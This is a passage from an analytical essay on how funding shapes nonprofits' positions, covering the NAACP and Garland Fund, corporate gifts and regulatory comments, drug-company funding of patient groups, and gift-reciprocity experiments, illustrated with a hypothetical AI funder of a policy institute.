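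The grant went to the schools campaign alone partly by accident. The stock market crash shrank the Fund, and in 1933 the board approved $10,000 for work on schools and transport, half of what the committee had asked for. The following year the NAACP's new counsel, Charles Hamilton Houston, decided that this was too little for two national campaigns and chose schools. Francis accepts that the work against lynching never stopped, but it shrank from a campaign aimed at Congress, the president and the courts to one aimed only at Congress.

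### From co-optation to mutual remaking

The legal historian John Fabian Witt answered Francis in a published exchange. In Dan Ernst's summary, *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020), the two "debate exactly who captured whom", and Witt contends that the NAACP's leaders co-opted the Fund's money for an agenda they already had.

Much of the evidence for this comes from Witt's (2020) draft chapters for a book on the Fund. In its 1909 founding platform, the NAACP demanded "a free and complete education" for black Americans. The first item on its 1911 agenda was a plan to study their schools. In February 1923, the board set up a committee on education in southern schools, on a motion by W.E.B. Du Bois, the scholar who edited the NAACP's magazine. Lynchings fell by two-thirds between 1920 and the middle of the decade. Johnson credited the NAACP's publicity and, as Witt tells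 it, began looking for a new priority. By 1926 the NAACP had decided not to spend all of the Fund's anti-lynching money and had put part of it into savings.

The Fund, meanwhile, was refusing to pay for children's schooling. Baldwin told Du Bois in January 1925 that black education was "a little out of our field", and much richer foundations already supported it. Du Bois and Johnson had asked for $5,000 to study southern schools, and they won over Baldwin's colleagues by arguing that white unions would stay weak while employers could draw on uneducated and unorganized black workers. The Fund approved the study in May 1925. On this evidence, the NAACP's leaders raised the subject of schools with a reluctant funder and described it in the funder's own terms.

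Francis and Witt seem to disagree about whether the Fund favoured education, but the word could mean either persuading adults or schooling children. Francis cites, among other documents, a 1924 proposal for "propaganda for economic and social emancipation", carried out educationally, which meant persuading adults. The Fund spent a fifth of its money on workers' education while turning down applications for schoolchildren. Even Johnson called the publicity against lynching an "educational campaign". The Fund's early enthusiasm for education is therefore poor evidence that it wanted the NAACP to sue over schools.

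Witt's case has gaps too. Johnson's May 1924 memorandum advising the Fund on how to help black Americans put the campaign against lynching first and a fair share of school money last, and Witt himself describes the item on schools as mostly an afterthought. Also, if a decline in lynchings had changed the NAACP's priorities, the board's attention should have shifted in the mid-1920s, but in Francis's count racial violence stayed first until 1931.

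Francis also has a general reply to the claim that the NAACP was acting strategically. She grants that organizations adjust their aims to survive, but considers this explanation incomplete because it ignores race. Johnson and White were negotiating with white people who controlled the money, and could not object as openly as an equal partner could. The committee that managed the grant had three members from the Fund and two from the NAACP.

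*Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt, 2022), a later lecture, puts more weight on labour. By 1929 the Fund had spent heavily on strikes and unions with little success, and Johnson and Ernst jointly argued that unions would keep failing until black workers could organize. The lecture also reports that the Fund paid barely $30,000 of the $100,000 it had promised, and that the lawsuits took only about 3 percent of its spending over 20 years. The NAACP and its legal arm continued the campaign for more than a decade after the Fund closed in 1941, so a wish to keep the Fund's money cannot explain the campaign's later years. It could still explain the start, since by 1941 the NAACP had lawyers and court victories that gave it its own reasons to go on.

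Witt no longer thinks that one side co-opted the other. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (Witt, 2025), he describes "neither capture nor cooptation, but instead mutual remaking". Black organizations took ideas about work and class from the labour movement, and labour organizations learned how badly the racism of white unions held them back. He also reports that Baldwin, the Fund's leading figure, sided with its Communist members against the 1930 grant. Given this division, it is hard to say that the Fund as a whole wanted any one thing from the NAACP. Any capture would have been by Ernst and a bare majority of the board, with Johnson among their allies.

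The companion piece, *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (Witt, 2025), presents Du Bois, Johnson and White as deliberately joining the interests of black and white workers as a strategy. *The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (2025), a review of Witt's finished book, similarly rejects the view that the school cases were a respectable project of elite lawyers and philanthropists. But Francis's account remains influential among activists. The Forge, a publication for community organizers, retells it as a story of the NAACP resisting the Fund's new guidelines.

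### What would separate the readings

Francis and Witt agree on most of the events: the NAACP's work against lynching first attracted the Fund, Johnson belonged to both organizations, the grant proposal came from a committee of the Fund, and education later became the NAACP's leading cause. They disagree about what the NAACP's leaders would have done with the same money and no conditions, a question that is also the test for the institute's workshops. Nobody can observe this directly, but the two readings lead to different predictions about the surrounding records.

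| Evidence | If the Fund captured the NAACP | If the NAACP co-opted the Fund | If each changed the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NAACP's spending of its own money, 1923 to 1929 | Little for schools | A growing share for schools | More for schools after the study of 1925 |
| Its requests to other donors in those years | Mainly for work against lynching | Often for work on schools | For schools, increasingly with arguments about labour |
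| Private letters between its leaders | Regret at giving up work on lynching | Satisfaction at winning money for their own plan | Changes of mind about race and class |
| Similar organizations without the grant | Stay with racial violence | Turn to schools as well | Turn to schools, with less interest in labour |

Some of this evidence exists, and it is mixed. The 1909 platform and the 1923 committee show that the Fund did not impose a new cause on the NAACP. Interest in schooling was also growing among black Americans who had no connection with the Fund. The Virginia Teachers' Association grew from 200 members in 1920 to 3,000 in 1930. But Johnson's 1924 ranking and the board minutes show that schools were a much lower priority than racial violence until the grant arrived. Most plausibly, the Fund's money moved an existing but minor concern to the top of the agenda, with help from NAACP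 leaders who had their own reasons to want it there.

That would be influence, but probably not mission drift, because education had been part of the NAACP's mission from the beginning. A researcher comparing its activities with its founding platform would have found no gap, even though the organization had changed its main cause.

The NAACP case applies only partly to an AI funder. Ernst told White what kind of proposal he wanted, and the Fund's members helped manage the grant. If an AI made unrestricted grants and never wrote to the director, historians would have no letters like White's. They would have mostly minutes and accounts, and the NAACP's minutes alone support more than one interpretation.

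## Changed by the funder or chosen by the funder

The NAACP had called for better schooling since 1909, so the Garland Fund may have picked a grantee that already agreed with it. Whenever a grantee and its funder want the same thing, their agreement could come from influence, where the funding changes what the grantee does or says, or from selection, where funders choose organizations that already suit them and so change which ones exist and grow.

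Suppose an AI funder renews the policy institute's grant three times, and the institute then publishes a report in favour of letting AI systems own property. If the institute opposed the idea before the first grant, the money may have changed its position. If its director had already argued for the idea for ten years, the funder more likely chose the institute for that reason. Someone who read only the report and the list of donors could not tell which had happened.

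The difference might show if the grant ended. An institute that had changed its position for the money could change it back, while one that had always held the position would keep it but have $800,000 a year less to spend on presenting it to legislators.

A funder may choose an institute that already mostly agrees with it, and the institute may then drop its remaining objections after receiving the grant. The two may also come to agree for an outside reason, such as a court ruling that persuades them both. Comparing funded and unfunded organizations at one point in time doesn't separate these causes. Following the same organization through years with and without a grant separates them better.

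### Corporate gifts and comments on US regulations

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, did this for large American companies and the nonprofits that their foundations support. Before a US federal agency makes a rule final, it has to publish a proposal, accept public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days, and consider them. Companies comment to protect their business, and nonprofits comment too. A regulator may find a company's claim more credible when a charity with no apparent stake agrees, and may not know that the company gives the charity money, because the details are hard to find in the foundation's tax returns.

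The study used 981,232 comments that organizations submitted between 2003 and 2016. Of the 1,397 companies that had been in the Fortune 500 or the S&P 500, two lists of large American companies, 892 commented on at least one rule and 532 had a foundation. About 11,000 nonprofits had received a grant from one of these foundations and commented at least once. The researchers paired every company with every nonprofit in each year, which gave about 122 million observations.

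In an average year, only 0.175 percent of company-nonprofit pairs commented on the same rule, since most companies and nonprofits have no connection to each other. The figure was higher if the company's foundation had given to the nonprofit in that year or the year before, though how much higher depends on the comparison.

| What the comparison allows for | Increase after a recent gift, in percentage points | Increase relative to the average |
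|---|---|---|
| The year | 1.167 | 667 percent |
| The year, the company and the nonprofit | 0.727 | 415 percent |
| The year and the particular pair | 0.133 | 76 percent |
| The pair, and how active each side was that year | 0.080 | 46 percent |

The first comparison sets pairs with a recent gift against all the others. Much of the difference between them probably has nothing to do with the gift, because drug companies tend to give to medical charities and both comment on medical rules. The third compares how often the same pair, such as a drug company and one particular charity, commented on the same rules just after a gift and in their other years. Their shared interest in medicine is there in all of those years, so it cannot explain a difference between years. The remaining increase is 76 percent, or 46 percent after allowing for years in which either side was unusually active.

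The difference is almost nine-tenths smaller in the third comparison than in the first, so most of the raw association between gifts and joint commenting seems to come from which nonprofits companies support. Some of it could still be influence, because a comparison over time would find no change if a charity had taken a company's money every year since 2003 and always followed the company's position.

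Gifts from the year before the comments strongly predicted joint commenting, while gifts from the same year predicted it only weakly. In the strictest comparison, gifts from the year after did not predict it at all. If companies and charities had simply been growing closer, later gifts should have predicted joint commenting too. The result also counts against the idea that companies mainly reward nonprofits after a helpful comment.

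Two organizations can comment on the same rule and disagree about it, so the study also measured how similar their comments were, based on the words in each and giving more weight to rare words. After a recent gift, a nonprofit's comment was closer to its donor's by 4.7 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the similarity scores vary). When the study compared the same pair with and without a recent gift, the figure was 6.1 percent. Both differences are small, and the second is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent.

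Bertrand and colleagues measured how negative each comment was, using a list of negative words, and found that gifts made no difference to how closely a grantee's tone matched its donor's. They take this as a sign that grantees were not borrowing their donors' vocabulary to argue against them. But the result also gives no sign that a gift brings a grantee's attitude closer to its donor's. Counting negative words is a crude way to measure a position, since a nonprofit can oppose a rule politely. The study has much better evidence that nonprofits comment more after a gift than that they write something different.

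One of its examples shows how hard it can be to judge a single case. In 2010, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that works to make housing and credit affordable for poor families. The next year, the bank and the institute both complained that a proposed mortgage rule would be too hard on borrowers who could not afford a large down payment. Greenlining's complaint suited the bank, but a nonprofit with that mission could easily have held the same view without the bank's money.

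The gifts also seem to help companies with regulators. When an agency finalizes a rule, it publishes a discussion of the comments. That discussion was 16 percent of a standard deviation closer to a company's own comment if a recent grantee of the company had also commented on the rule. Among agencies that usually name commenters, such companies got 33 percent more citations and were more than twice as likely to be cited at all. Controlling for what the companies spent on lobbying the agency did not change these results. However, the researchers could not observe every meeting and phone call, and a company may recruit its grantees to comment on the same rules where it argues hardest itself.

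The companies gave roughly $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as they did, nearly half of what they spent lobbying the same agencies. Much of the donated money may have had no political purpose.

### Comments for sale or comments facilitation

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for these results. Under "comments for sale", nonprofits change what they tell regulators in return for money. Under "comments facilitation", a company finds a nonprofit that already agrees with it about a coming rule and gives the nonprofit the money it needs to comment. The gift doesn't change the nonprofit's opinion.

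In facilitation, the company first selects a nonprofit for its opinion. If the nonprofit would otherwise have stayed silent, the money also influences what it does. So the readings differ on whether a gift changes what a nonprofit says or only its ability to say it.

Comparing each pair with itself rules out the simplest kind of selection, in which a company supports nonprofits that always agree with it. Selection could explain the remaining 76 percent only if the agreement were temporary and the company noticed it and donated in the right year. *Hall of Mirrors* accepts that this is possible but questions whether companies can target their gifts so precisely.

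Its own description of lobbying makes such targeting fairly plausible. Large companies employ specialists in Washington who follow the agencies every day and call on allies, including nonprofits, when a rule is coming. These specialists would often know well in advance which rule mattered to the company, and could find out which charities had views on it. An AI funder that could read everything nonprofits publish might do this even more easily. The timing is therefore good evidence that gifts and comments are connected, but it does not show that the gifts changed anyone's opinion.

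The similarity of the texts could help settle this, because facilitation does not require a nonprofit to write anything new. Ideally, a test would compare what a nonprofit said about one question before and after a gift, but organizations rarely comment on the same rule twice, so the researchers compared comments sent to the same agency by nonprofits of the same type and companies in the same industry. Comments were more similar after a gift by 3.2 percent of a standard deviation, again significant only at the 10 percent level. This slightly favours the comments-for-sale explanation, though a company could still have given when it and the nonprofit happened to agree more than usual.

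Individual cases come closer to the ideal test, and two of them look much more like influence than selection. In Ohio, the leader of the Greater Abyssinia Baptist Church had expressed concerns about an electricity plan from the utility FirstEnergy, and members of his congregation had marched against it. FirstEnergy's foundation gave the church $100,000 in 2016, and the same year he was the first to sign a letter from local clergy supporting the plan. In Florida, the state branch of the NAACP sent regulators comments copied word for word from the lobbying material of a utility that had given it $225,000.

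In other cases, funders chose grantees whose work already suited them. In a leaked budget document, the Mobil Foundation, which belonged to the oil company, explained how most of its proposed grants for 1994 would benefit Mobil. One was $15,000 for a marine research station in Bermuda. The foundation said the director's findings were "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities" and might influence legislation. Journalists and campaigners publicized most of these cases because they were striking, so the cases show that funders both change and select grantees, but not how often they do either.

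Research and policy organizations, such as the institute, may be less responsive to gifts. They commented more than other nonprofits anyway, and gifts seemed to increase their commenting less, although the statistical evidence for this is marginal. Facilitation would explain this pattern, since an organization with analysts on its staff can comment without a gift. Comments for sale would also explain it, if these organizations worry more about their reputation for independence.

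Regulators can be misled whether funding changes a charity's position or goes to charities that already agreed with the funder. If companies pay only the charities that agree with them, a regulator hears less from charities that disagree and have no money. It may then mistake several comments for independent support when one company funded all the charities that wrote them.

Comparing texts in this way also requires a funder that states its views in public, and an AI funder might never do so.

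### Patient groups funded by drug companies

Patient groups are nonprofits that represent people with a particular disease. They advise public bodies on which drugs to approve or pay for, and many take money from the companies that make those drugs. Studies of these groups examine more directly whether funded organizations take their funders' side.

Lexchin (2019), in *Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views*, found no sign that money from drug companies was associated with patient groups' views of the drugs. Two Canadian programmes, one for cancer drugs and one for other medicines, recommend whether public drug plans should pay for a drug. Patient groups can send them submissions but must declare any money from drug companies. Lexchin collected 372 submissions from 93 groups, and 87 percent of the submissions declared such money. Two readers who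 did not know which groups had declared it judged whether each submission was positive, neutral or negative about the drug.

Of the 216 submissions from groups that received money from the drug's own maker, 191 (88 percent) were positive. All 29 from groups that received money only from other companies were positive, as were 22 of the 23 from groups with no drug-company money. The differences are not statistically significant, and they count slightly against the idea that a company's money makes a group more likely to support its drug.

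If the groups without drug-company money were almost all positive, money cannot be the main reason patient groups praise drugs. Lexchin suggests that groups write in because they already believe a drug will help their members. This is selection too, but the groups select themselves by deciding when to speak.

Since 22 of 23 unfunded groups already approve, funding can hardly make the funded groups more positive. It might still affect how strongly they argue or whether they mention the price, but sorting views into three categories would miss that. Until September 2017, the cancer programme also barred submissions from groups that got more than half of their operating funds from one company, so the study may lack the most dependent groups.

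Views varied more where a decision was less obviously good for patients. Of 20 submissions about cheaper near-copies of biological drugs, five were positive, ten neutral and five negative. But all but one of those groups had money from the maker of the original, the maker of the copy or both, so there was almost nobody to compare them with. When the cancer programme provisionally recommended against paying for a drug, groups with money from the drug's maker disagreed in 17 of 19 cases. Too few groups without such money responded to show whether they would have disagreed less often.

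Two systematic reviews reach different conclusions about patient groups. *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020) reports that funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests. *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* (Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the effect of funding on organizations' views "remains unclear".

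The reviews disagree mostly because they counted different studies. Fabbri and colleagues searched until January 2018, a year before Lexchin's results appeared, and found four relevant studies:

- Six European groups with industry money all supported a larger role for drug companies in informing patients, while none of five groups without it did. On broadcast advertising of drugs, however, the two kinds of group hardly differed.
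- When a US agency proposed guidelines to reduce the harm from opioid painkillers, 15 of 17 groups without industry money supported them, against four of nine with money from opioid makers.
- Of 147 American groups that opposed a plan to cut spending on expensive drugs, 110 had industry money.
- On breast cancer screening, websites of groups with industry money covered an average of 3.7 out of 17 points about possible harms, against 10 for the other groups. With only 16 groups, this difference was not statistically significant.

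The opioid result is the most persuasive of these, because it compares funded and unfunded groups on a question where the companies had a clear interest. The study of the spending plan is much weaker evidence, because three-quarters of the groups that opposed the plan had industry money, but so do most American patient groups. One survey that Lexchin cites found industry funding in just over two-thirds of groups, and another found it in 83 percent of large groups.

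Khabsa and colleagues counted only two studies of the effect on organizations' views, the one on breast cancer screening and Lexchin's. They mentioned the opioid study in their introduction but left it out of their results. With one study on each side, it was reasonable for them to call the effect "unclear".

The pattern was clearer among individuals who spoke at US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meetings on painkillers and anaesthetics. Speakers who disclosed a financial tie had about six times the odds of supporting a drug's approval, although the true figure could plausibly be between 1.3 and 29. Most of these ties were payments for travel and other meeting expenses. A company that pays for patients to attend has an obvious reason to invite those who liked its drug, so the difference could easily come from whom companies chose to invite.

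The studies also covered different kinds of decision. The four in the 2020 review concerned disputes in which the reviewers thought that companies' interests conflicted with those of patients or the public. In Lexchin's study, patients and companies usually both wanted public plans to pay for the drug. Funded groups may therefore differ noticeably from unfunded ones only when those interests conflict. If so, years of the institute's ordinary reports on technology would be little guide to how it would treat a bill to freeze its funder's money.

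Even a clear difference between funded and unfunded groups would not show that funding changed the groups' positions, because sponsors may have chosen groups that already agreed with them. The 2020 review acknowledges this possibility. All 26 of its studies looked at groups at only one point in time, and the reviewers rated the evidence on groups' positions as very low in quality.

More recent work has not settled the matter. *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare* (Gentilini, Parvanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 articles, 30 of which deal with conflicts of interest. Most of those 30 describe payments or the rules for disclosing and managing them. The review also notes a lack of studies on what share of patient groups' budgets comes from drug companies and on whether this money has replaced government grants. Without such figures, it is hard to tell which groups depend on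 their sponsors.

### Where the drug companies' money goes

If drug companies select the groups they fund, their payments should follow their commercial interests. Gentilini and Parvanova (2023), in *Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK*, tested this on payments in 2020, when 74 companies gave £22.6 million to 341 groups. For each payment, they checked whether the company had a drug on the market or in development for a disease the group covered. They counted a payment to Myeloma UK as a definite match if the company had a drug for myeloma, a blood cancer. A payment from the same company to Blood Cancer UK was a probable match, because that charity covers a wider class of diseases.

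Definite matches made up 56 percent of the money and probable ones another 34 percent, so 90 percent went to groups in areas where the company had a commercial interest. For disease-specific groups, the figure was 97 percent. Mulinari, Vilhelmsson and colleagues (2020) looked for a similar connection in 1,337 payment reports in *Five years of pharmaceutical industry funding of patient organisations in Sweden*. According to the UK study, they found that funding was associated with drug marketing.

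This is strong evidence that companies choose groups by disease, but much weaker evidence that they choose them by opinion, because Gentilini and Parvanova did not record what the groups said. A company with a myeloma drug might support a myeloma charity that criticizes its prices. The figure is also high partly because the categories are broad, so a large company with dozens of products will match many groups by chance. A company that hoped to change a group's views would also start with groups in its own field, so the pattern fits influence as well as selection.

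In the opinion article *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement*, Hennessy, Fahey and Larkin (2024) argue that companies choose patient groups by their opinions. They write that companies may work with groups that share their priorities and pass over others, or even provide the first money for a new group when they have a product to launch. In their account, the favoured groups become louder while the rest struggle to be heard. They believe that funding also biases the groups' views, but this selection could change what the public hears from patients even if every group kept its views.

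### How a whole field can shift

By choosing which groups to support, a funder could shift the balance of money between two sides of a debate even if no group changed its view. Suppose there are 20 policy groups with budgets of $1 million each. Ten think AI systems should be able to own property, and ten think they should not. A funder that agrees with the first ten supports them, and their budgets grow by 10 percent a year while the other budgets stay level.

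After ten years, each supporter of AI property has a budget of $1 million × 1.1^10, or about $2.59 million. The ten supporters together have $25.9 million, and the ten opponents still have $10 million. Supporters now hold 72 percent of the field's money, up from 50 percent, although no group has changed its view. After twenty years at the same rates, they would hold 87 percent.

A legislator would notice the difference, because the supporters could hire more analysts, publish more reports and attend more hearings. But a survey that counted each group once would still show ten on each side. A researcher who compared each group's statements from the first and last years would correctly conclude that the funder had not changed anyone's mind.

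The supporters' share of the field's money can also rise because groups change their views. To separate the two causes, let s be a group's share of all budgets, and let v be 1 if the group supports AI property and 0 if it does not. Adding up s × v over all the groups gives the supporters' share. The change in that total over a period has two parts:

- Growth: each group's change in s, multiplied by the average of its v at the start and the end.
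- Changed views: each group's change in v, multiplied by the average of its s at the start and the end.

The two parts always add up to the whole change. If the ten supporters grow as before but two of the opponents also change their minds, supporters end up with $27.9 million out of $35.9 million, or 78 percent, a rise of about 28 points. Each of the two converts had 5 percent of all budgets at the start and 2.8 percent at the end, an average of 3.9 percent. Together, their changes of mind therefore account for about 8 points, and growth accounts for the other 20.

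| What happens in ten years | Supporters' final share | Points from growth | Points from changed views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten supporters grow, nobody changes their mind | 72 percent | 22 | 0 |
| All budgets stay level, four opponents change their minds | 70 percent | 0 | 20 |
| Ten supporters grow, two opponents change their minds | 78 percent | 20 | 8 |

The first two cases end with almost the same division of money, so a researcher who knew only the totals could not tell them apart. The calculation is easy for a researcher who knows each group's budget and position in both years. The researcher can also include groups that open or close, by giving them a budget share of zero in any year they did not exist. A new group that a company paid to set up would then add to growth.

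The split does not show what caused either part. A group may grow because the public has become interested in its subject, and it may change its mind because of new evidence. Attributing growth to selection requires showing that the funder's grants paid for it. Attributing a change of mind to influence requires a comparison like the one in *Hall of Mirrors*, between years with and without the money.

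Selection on this scale would also be expensive. If the funder paid for all of the supporters' growth, it would spend about $75 million over the ten years. By the tenth year, it would be giving each supporter $1.6 million of a $2.6 million budget, or 61 percent. A group chosen purely for its opinions might by then depend on the funder's money, which would give it a financial reason not to change them. If the money stopped a group from changing its mind, the funder would have influenced it, but someone comparing the group's statements over the years would find no change.

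## How funders influence grantees without instructions

A funder can keep a group from changing its mind even if the funder never asks for that or wants it. This could happen because grantees guess what the funder wants, feel indebted to it, hire different people, or come to believe what suits them.

### Orders, conditions and bargains

Suppose the policy institute has drafted a report recommending strict limits on what AI systems may own. If the AI funder's trustees tell the director to drop the report, that is an order. If the grant agreement forbids the institute to publish on AI property without the trustees' approval, that is a written condition. In a tacit bargain, nobody mentions the report, but the director and the trustees both understand that the grant depends on the institute not publishing it, and the trustees would in fact end the grant if it did.

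A funder can influence a grantee without giving it instructions. For example, a nonprofit's director may soften a report for fear of losing a grant, even though the funder has asked for nothing and might have renewed the grant whatever the report said.

Historians can find orders in old letters, such as those between Ernst and White about the NAACP's plans, and conditions in grant agreements. A tacit bargain is much harder to distinguish from influence without instruction, because both leave the same evidence of a grant, silence and a milder report. They differ in what the funder would have done if the report had been harsher. If the trustees promised never to punish a grantee for its views, and kept the promise, the bargain would end, but the influence would continue if a director did not believe them and kept softening reports.

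### Guessing what the funder wants

Anticipatory compliance means doing what one expects a funder to want, without being asked. A director who wants a grant renewed has a reason to do this. In a simple model, the strength of that reason is the expected cost of an unwelcome report to the director's institute. That cost is the size of the grant, times the fraction the institute could not replace, times how much the director believes the report would lower the chance of renewal.

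Suppose the director believes that the report would lower the chance of renewal by 5 percentage points, and that other funders would replace a quarter of the $800,000. The expected cost of the report is then 0.05 × $800,000 × 0.75 = $30,000 a year. If the grant were $200,000 and other funders would replace three quarters of it, the expected cost would be 0.05 × $200,000 × 0.25 = $2,500 a year. That is a twelfth as much, because the grant is a quarter of the size and the share that other funders wouldn't replace is a third as large.

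A cost of $30,000 is 1.5 percent of the institute's budget, and a director who thought the report important would probably publish it anyway. Smaller changes are more tempting. If the director believed that a gentler summary would reduce the fall from 5 points to 1, the expected cost would drop to $6,000, so rewriting one page would save an expected $24,000. Anticipating the funder's reaction is therefore more likely to affect wording and the choice of topics than to suppress whole reports. The expected cost may understate the director's worry, because it represents a small chance of losing $600,000 a year and having to dismiss staff.

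The 5-point figure is the director's estimate and may be wrong, and the director also has to guess which reports the funder would dislike. Suppose the director sees a 60 percent chance that a report would lower the odds of renewal by 5 points and a 40 percent chance that it would raise them by 5. The expected fall is then 1 point, and the expected cost is $6,000. If an AI funder never stated a view, most such guesses would be close to even, and the director's guess about the funder's reaction would hardly affect a report on school software. It could still affect a report on the bill to freeze money held for AI systems, because the director can work out which result would suit an AI funder without being told.

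Nonprofit directors report only modest pressure from foundations. Between September 2008 and January 2009, Silverman and Patterson surveyed American advocacy organizations that served minorities and poor people (*The effects of perceived funding trends on non-profit advocacy*). On average, government supplied 44 percent of their budgets and foundations 13 percent. Of the directors, 74 percent perceived no pressure from foundations to change their advocacy, and 12 percent felt pressure to do less of it. For government, the figures were 54 and 30 percent. A quarter said that individual donors pushed them to do more.

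Only 109 of the 1,489 organizations replied, so these percentages are rough. The questions covered pressure of any kind, so the answers mix explicit requests with directors' guesses about what funders wanted. A director who gave up an unwelcome subject years ago may also no longer feel pressure about it.

The answers about tax law come closer to showing anticipation. US law restricts nonprofits' lobbying and bars many of them from election campaigns, but it sets few limits on broader advocacy, such as public education. Yet 27 percent of the directors said that the restrictions made them do less advocacy. Silverman and Patterson attribute this to misunderstanding of the law. If so, many directors were limiting advocacy that the law mostly allows, and they could just as easily overestimate a funder's objections.

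Directors may also choose work that is easier to fund, without guessing what funders want. On a scale from 1 (extremely difficult) to 10 (extremely easy), they rated finding money at 6.2 for education and youth programmes, 4.7 for advocacy on the same subject, and 2.9 for advocacy on criminal justice reform. Their organizations spent 74 percent of their time on programmes and 25 percent on advocacy, although they were chosen for the survey as advocacy organizations.

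Other research, which Silverman and Patterson summarize, looks at what nonprofits do. Chaves and colleagues found that government money did not suppress lobbying or advocacy, and Leech found little connection between public funding and the amount of lobbying. Schmid and colleagues argued that funded organizations may still avoid advocacy that could lose them the government's goodwill. These claims are compatible, because a nonprofit can lobby as much as before while avoiding one subject. Grønbjerg observed that local politicians sometimes cut the funding of nonprofits whose advocacy threatened those politicians, so the fear of losing goodwill is sometimes justified.

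### Returning a favour

Grantees anticipate a funder's wishes because they hope for another grant. But people may also favour a giver when they expect nothing more from it. These two motives are usually impossible to separate. A doctor who prescribes a company's drug after attending its conference may feel grateful, want another invitation, or have learned something about the drug.

To separate them, the economists Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), in *You Owe Me*, asked students in Munich to buy products on behalf of other students. In each of 20 rounds, a decision maker chose between two producers' lotteries for a client. For example, one lottery might pay the client 5 or 11 tokens with equal probability, and the other 3 or 17. The decision maker was paid a fixed 20 tokens to choose in the client's interest. The producer who made the sale earned 16 tokens, and the other earned nothing. Before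 the choice, one producer could give the decision maker 2 tokens.

The design removed the usual reasons for returning a favour. The players were anonymous and changed partners after every round, so favouring a producer could not bring further gifts. Because producers decided whether to give a gift before they saw the products, a gift was no evidence of quality. Neither the producers nor the client found out which product the decision maker had picked.

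The gift still doubled the share of choices that went to the giver, from 34 to 68 percent.

| Product of the producer who could give | Chosen when gifts were impossible | Chosen after a gift | Chosen after the producer kept the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 34 percent | 68 percent | 21 percent |
| Worth 2 tokens more on average | 92 percent | 93 percent | 56 percent |
| Worth the same on average | 42 percent | 85 percent | 26 percent |
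| Worth 6 tokens less on average | Under 10 percent | 49 percent | Almost never |

In the last row, the giver's product was so much worse that no sensible client could have wanted it, but decision makers bought it almost half the time. When other students bought for themselves after receiving a gift, they chose such a product less than 5 percent of the time. People were much more willing to repay a gift with someone else's money. A nonprofit director is in a similar position, because most of the harm from a misleading report would fall on legislators and the public.

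Almost all of the decision makers strongly agreed that the producer had given the gift to influence them, and 62.5 percent admitted that it had strongly affected their decisions. Telling the clients about the gift and the choice made little difference.

Malmendier and Schmidt explain this with a model in which a gift makes the recipient care more about the giver's welfare. Suppose a decision maker cares equally about the client and both producers. Whichever producer she picks gains 16 tokens, so the producers' interests cancel out and she picks the better product for the client. Now suppose a gift from one producer raises the weight she puts on that producer's welfare from 1 to w. If the giver's product is worth 6 tokens less to the client, she weighs a gain of 16w − 16 from choosing it against a loss of 6. She will choose it if w is above 1.375, so the gift only has to make her care roughly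 38 percent more about the giver than about the others.

In this model, a gift has more effect the further it exceeds what the recipient expected. That would explain why a gift three times as large won only 50 percent of choices instead of 68, if decision makers took the larger gift for granted. Outside the laboratory, larger gifts can work better. In a study by Falk, a charity sent 10,000 letters asking for donations. Donations were 17 percent more frequent when the letter included a small gift and 75 percent more frequent when it included a large one.

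A director who has come to count on renewal may feel little gratitude for the fourth grant, but if the funder refused it, the director could see that as withholding a gift. In the experiment, producers who withheld a gift sold their product in only 56 percent of cases even when it was the better one, down from 92 percent. An AI funder that stopped paying might thus turn a mildly friendly institute hostile.

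The experiment is good evidence that a gift can influence people who have nothing further to gain. The version published in 2017 involved 740 students, according to the American Economic Association's *You owe me* (2017). But the decision makers received the tokens personally and acted anonymously, while a grant goes to an organization that signs its reports. They also knew what the producers wanted. A director who did not know what an AI funder wanted would not know how to repay it on most subjects. The experiment also did not test whether people feel indebted to a machine. They might instead feel indebted to the trustees who sign the letters.

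There is less evidence from nonprofits. Burton, writing for PR Watch, quotes Lexchin as saying that patient groups "feel the need to repay that gift", consciously or not. Lexchin's own study of Canadian patient groups found no sign of this, but nearly all the groups praised the drugs anyway.

### Hiring and boards

When a director who is grateful to the funder leaves, the choice of successor may affect the institute more than the director's gratitude did. A grant can influence this and later appointments without anyone at the funder suggesting a name. A large grant brings budgets, reports and deadlines, so the institute hires someone who has managed grants before. That person has learned elsewhere what funders like and helps choose the next analysts. The board also looks for members who get on well with foundations.

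Ordinary turnover could then change the institute's position, even if none of its analysts changed their minds. Suppose half of the analysts favour property rights for AI systems, a quarter leave each year regardless of their views, and 70 percent of their replacements are in favour. After t years, the share in favour would be 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.75^t, or about 65 percent after five years.

In 1986, Jenkins and Eckert combined newspaper records of protests in the American civil rights movement with data on funding. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides, they found that outside money followed the protests, so it did not start the movement. The money went mainly to moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and Jenkins and Eckert concluded that it "channeled" organizations in a more moderate direction. Funding declined after 1973,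 when the movement had become less disruptive.

But some funders gave to organizations they knew to be militant, apparently to support them, and the money did not seem to distract the movement from the more militant "Black power" agenda. The slides also cover work by Haines, who found that funding for moderate groups grew between 1950 and 1970 and argued that radicals' militancy had increased that funding. If so, funders were reacting to the movement at least as much as they were steering it.

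Funders who give mostly to moderate groups are selecting grantees rather than changing them. To show that grants influence groups through hiring, a study would have to show that the money led to new staff and that the new staff changed how the group behaved. Staggenborg's research on pro-choice organizations provides evidence for the second step. Professional activists tended to introduce formal rules and membership lists, which helped their organizations survive bad times, and professionalized organizations moved towards more institutionalized tactics. The first step is harder to show, because organizations with professional staff probably write better grant applications, so the hires may have led to the grants. A researcher would need the dates of both to know which came first.

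Silverman and Patterson report that O'Regan and Oster found that boards of nonprofits with government contracts concentrated more on financial oversight and on arguing for continued government support, and less on their other work. Part of this shift is compliance, since a government contract brings rules that the board has to follow. Arguing for government support is less likely to be a contractual duty, and it gives the board an interest in its funder's budget.

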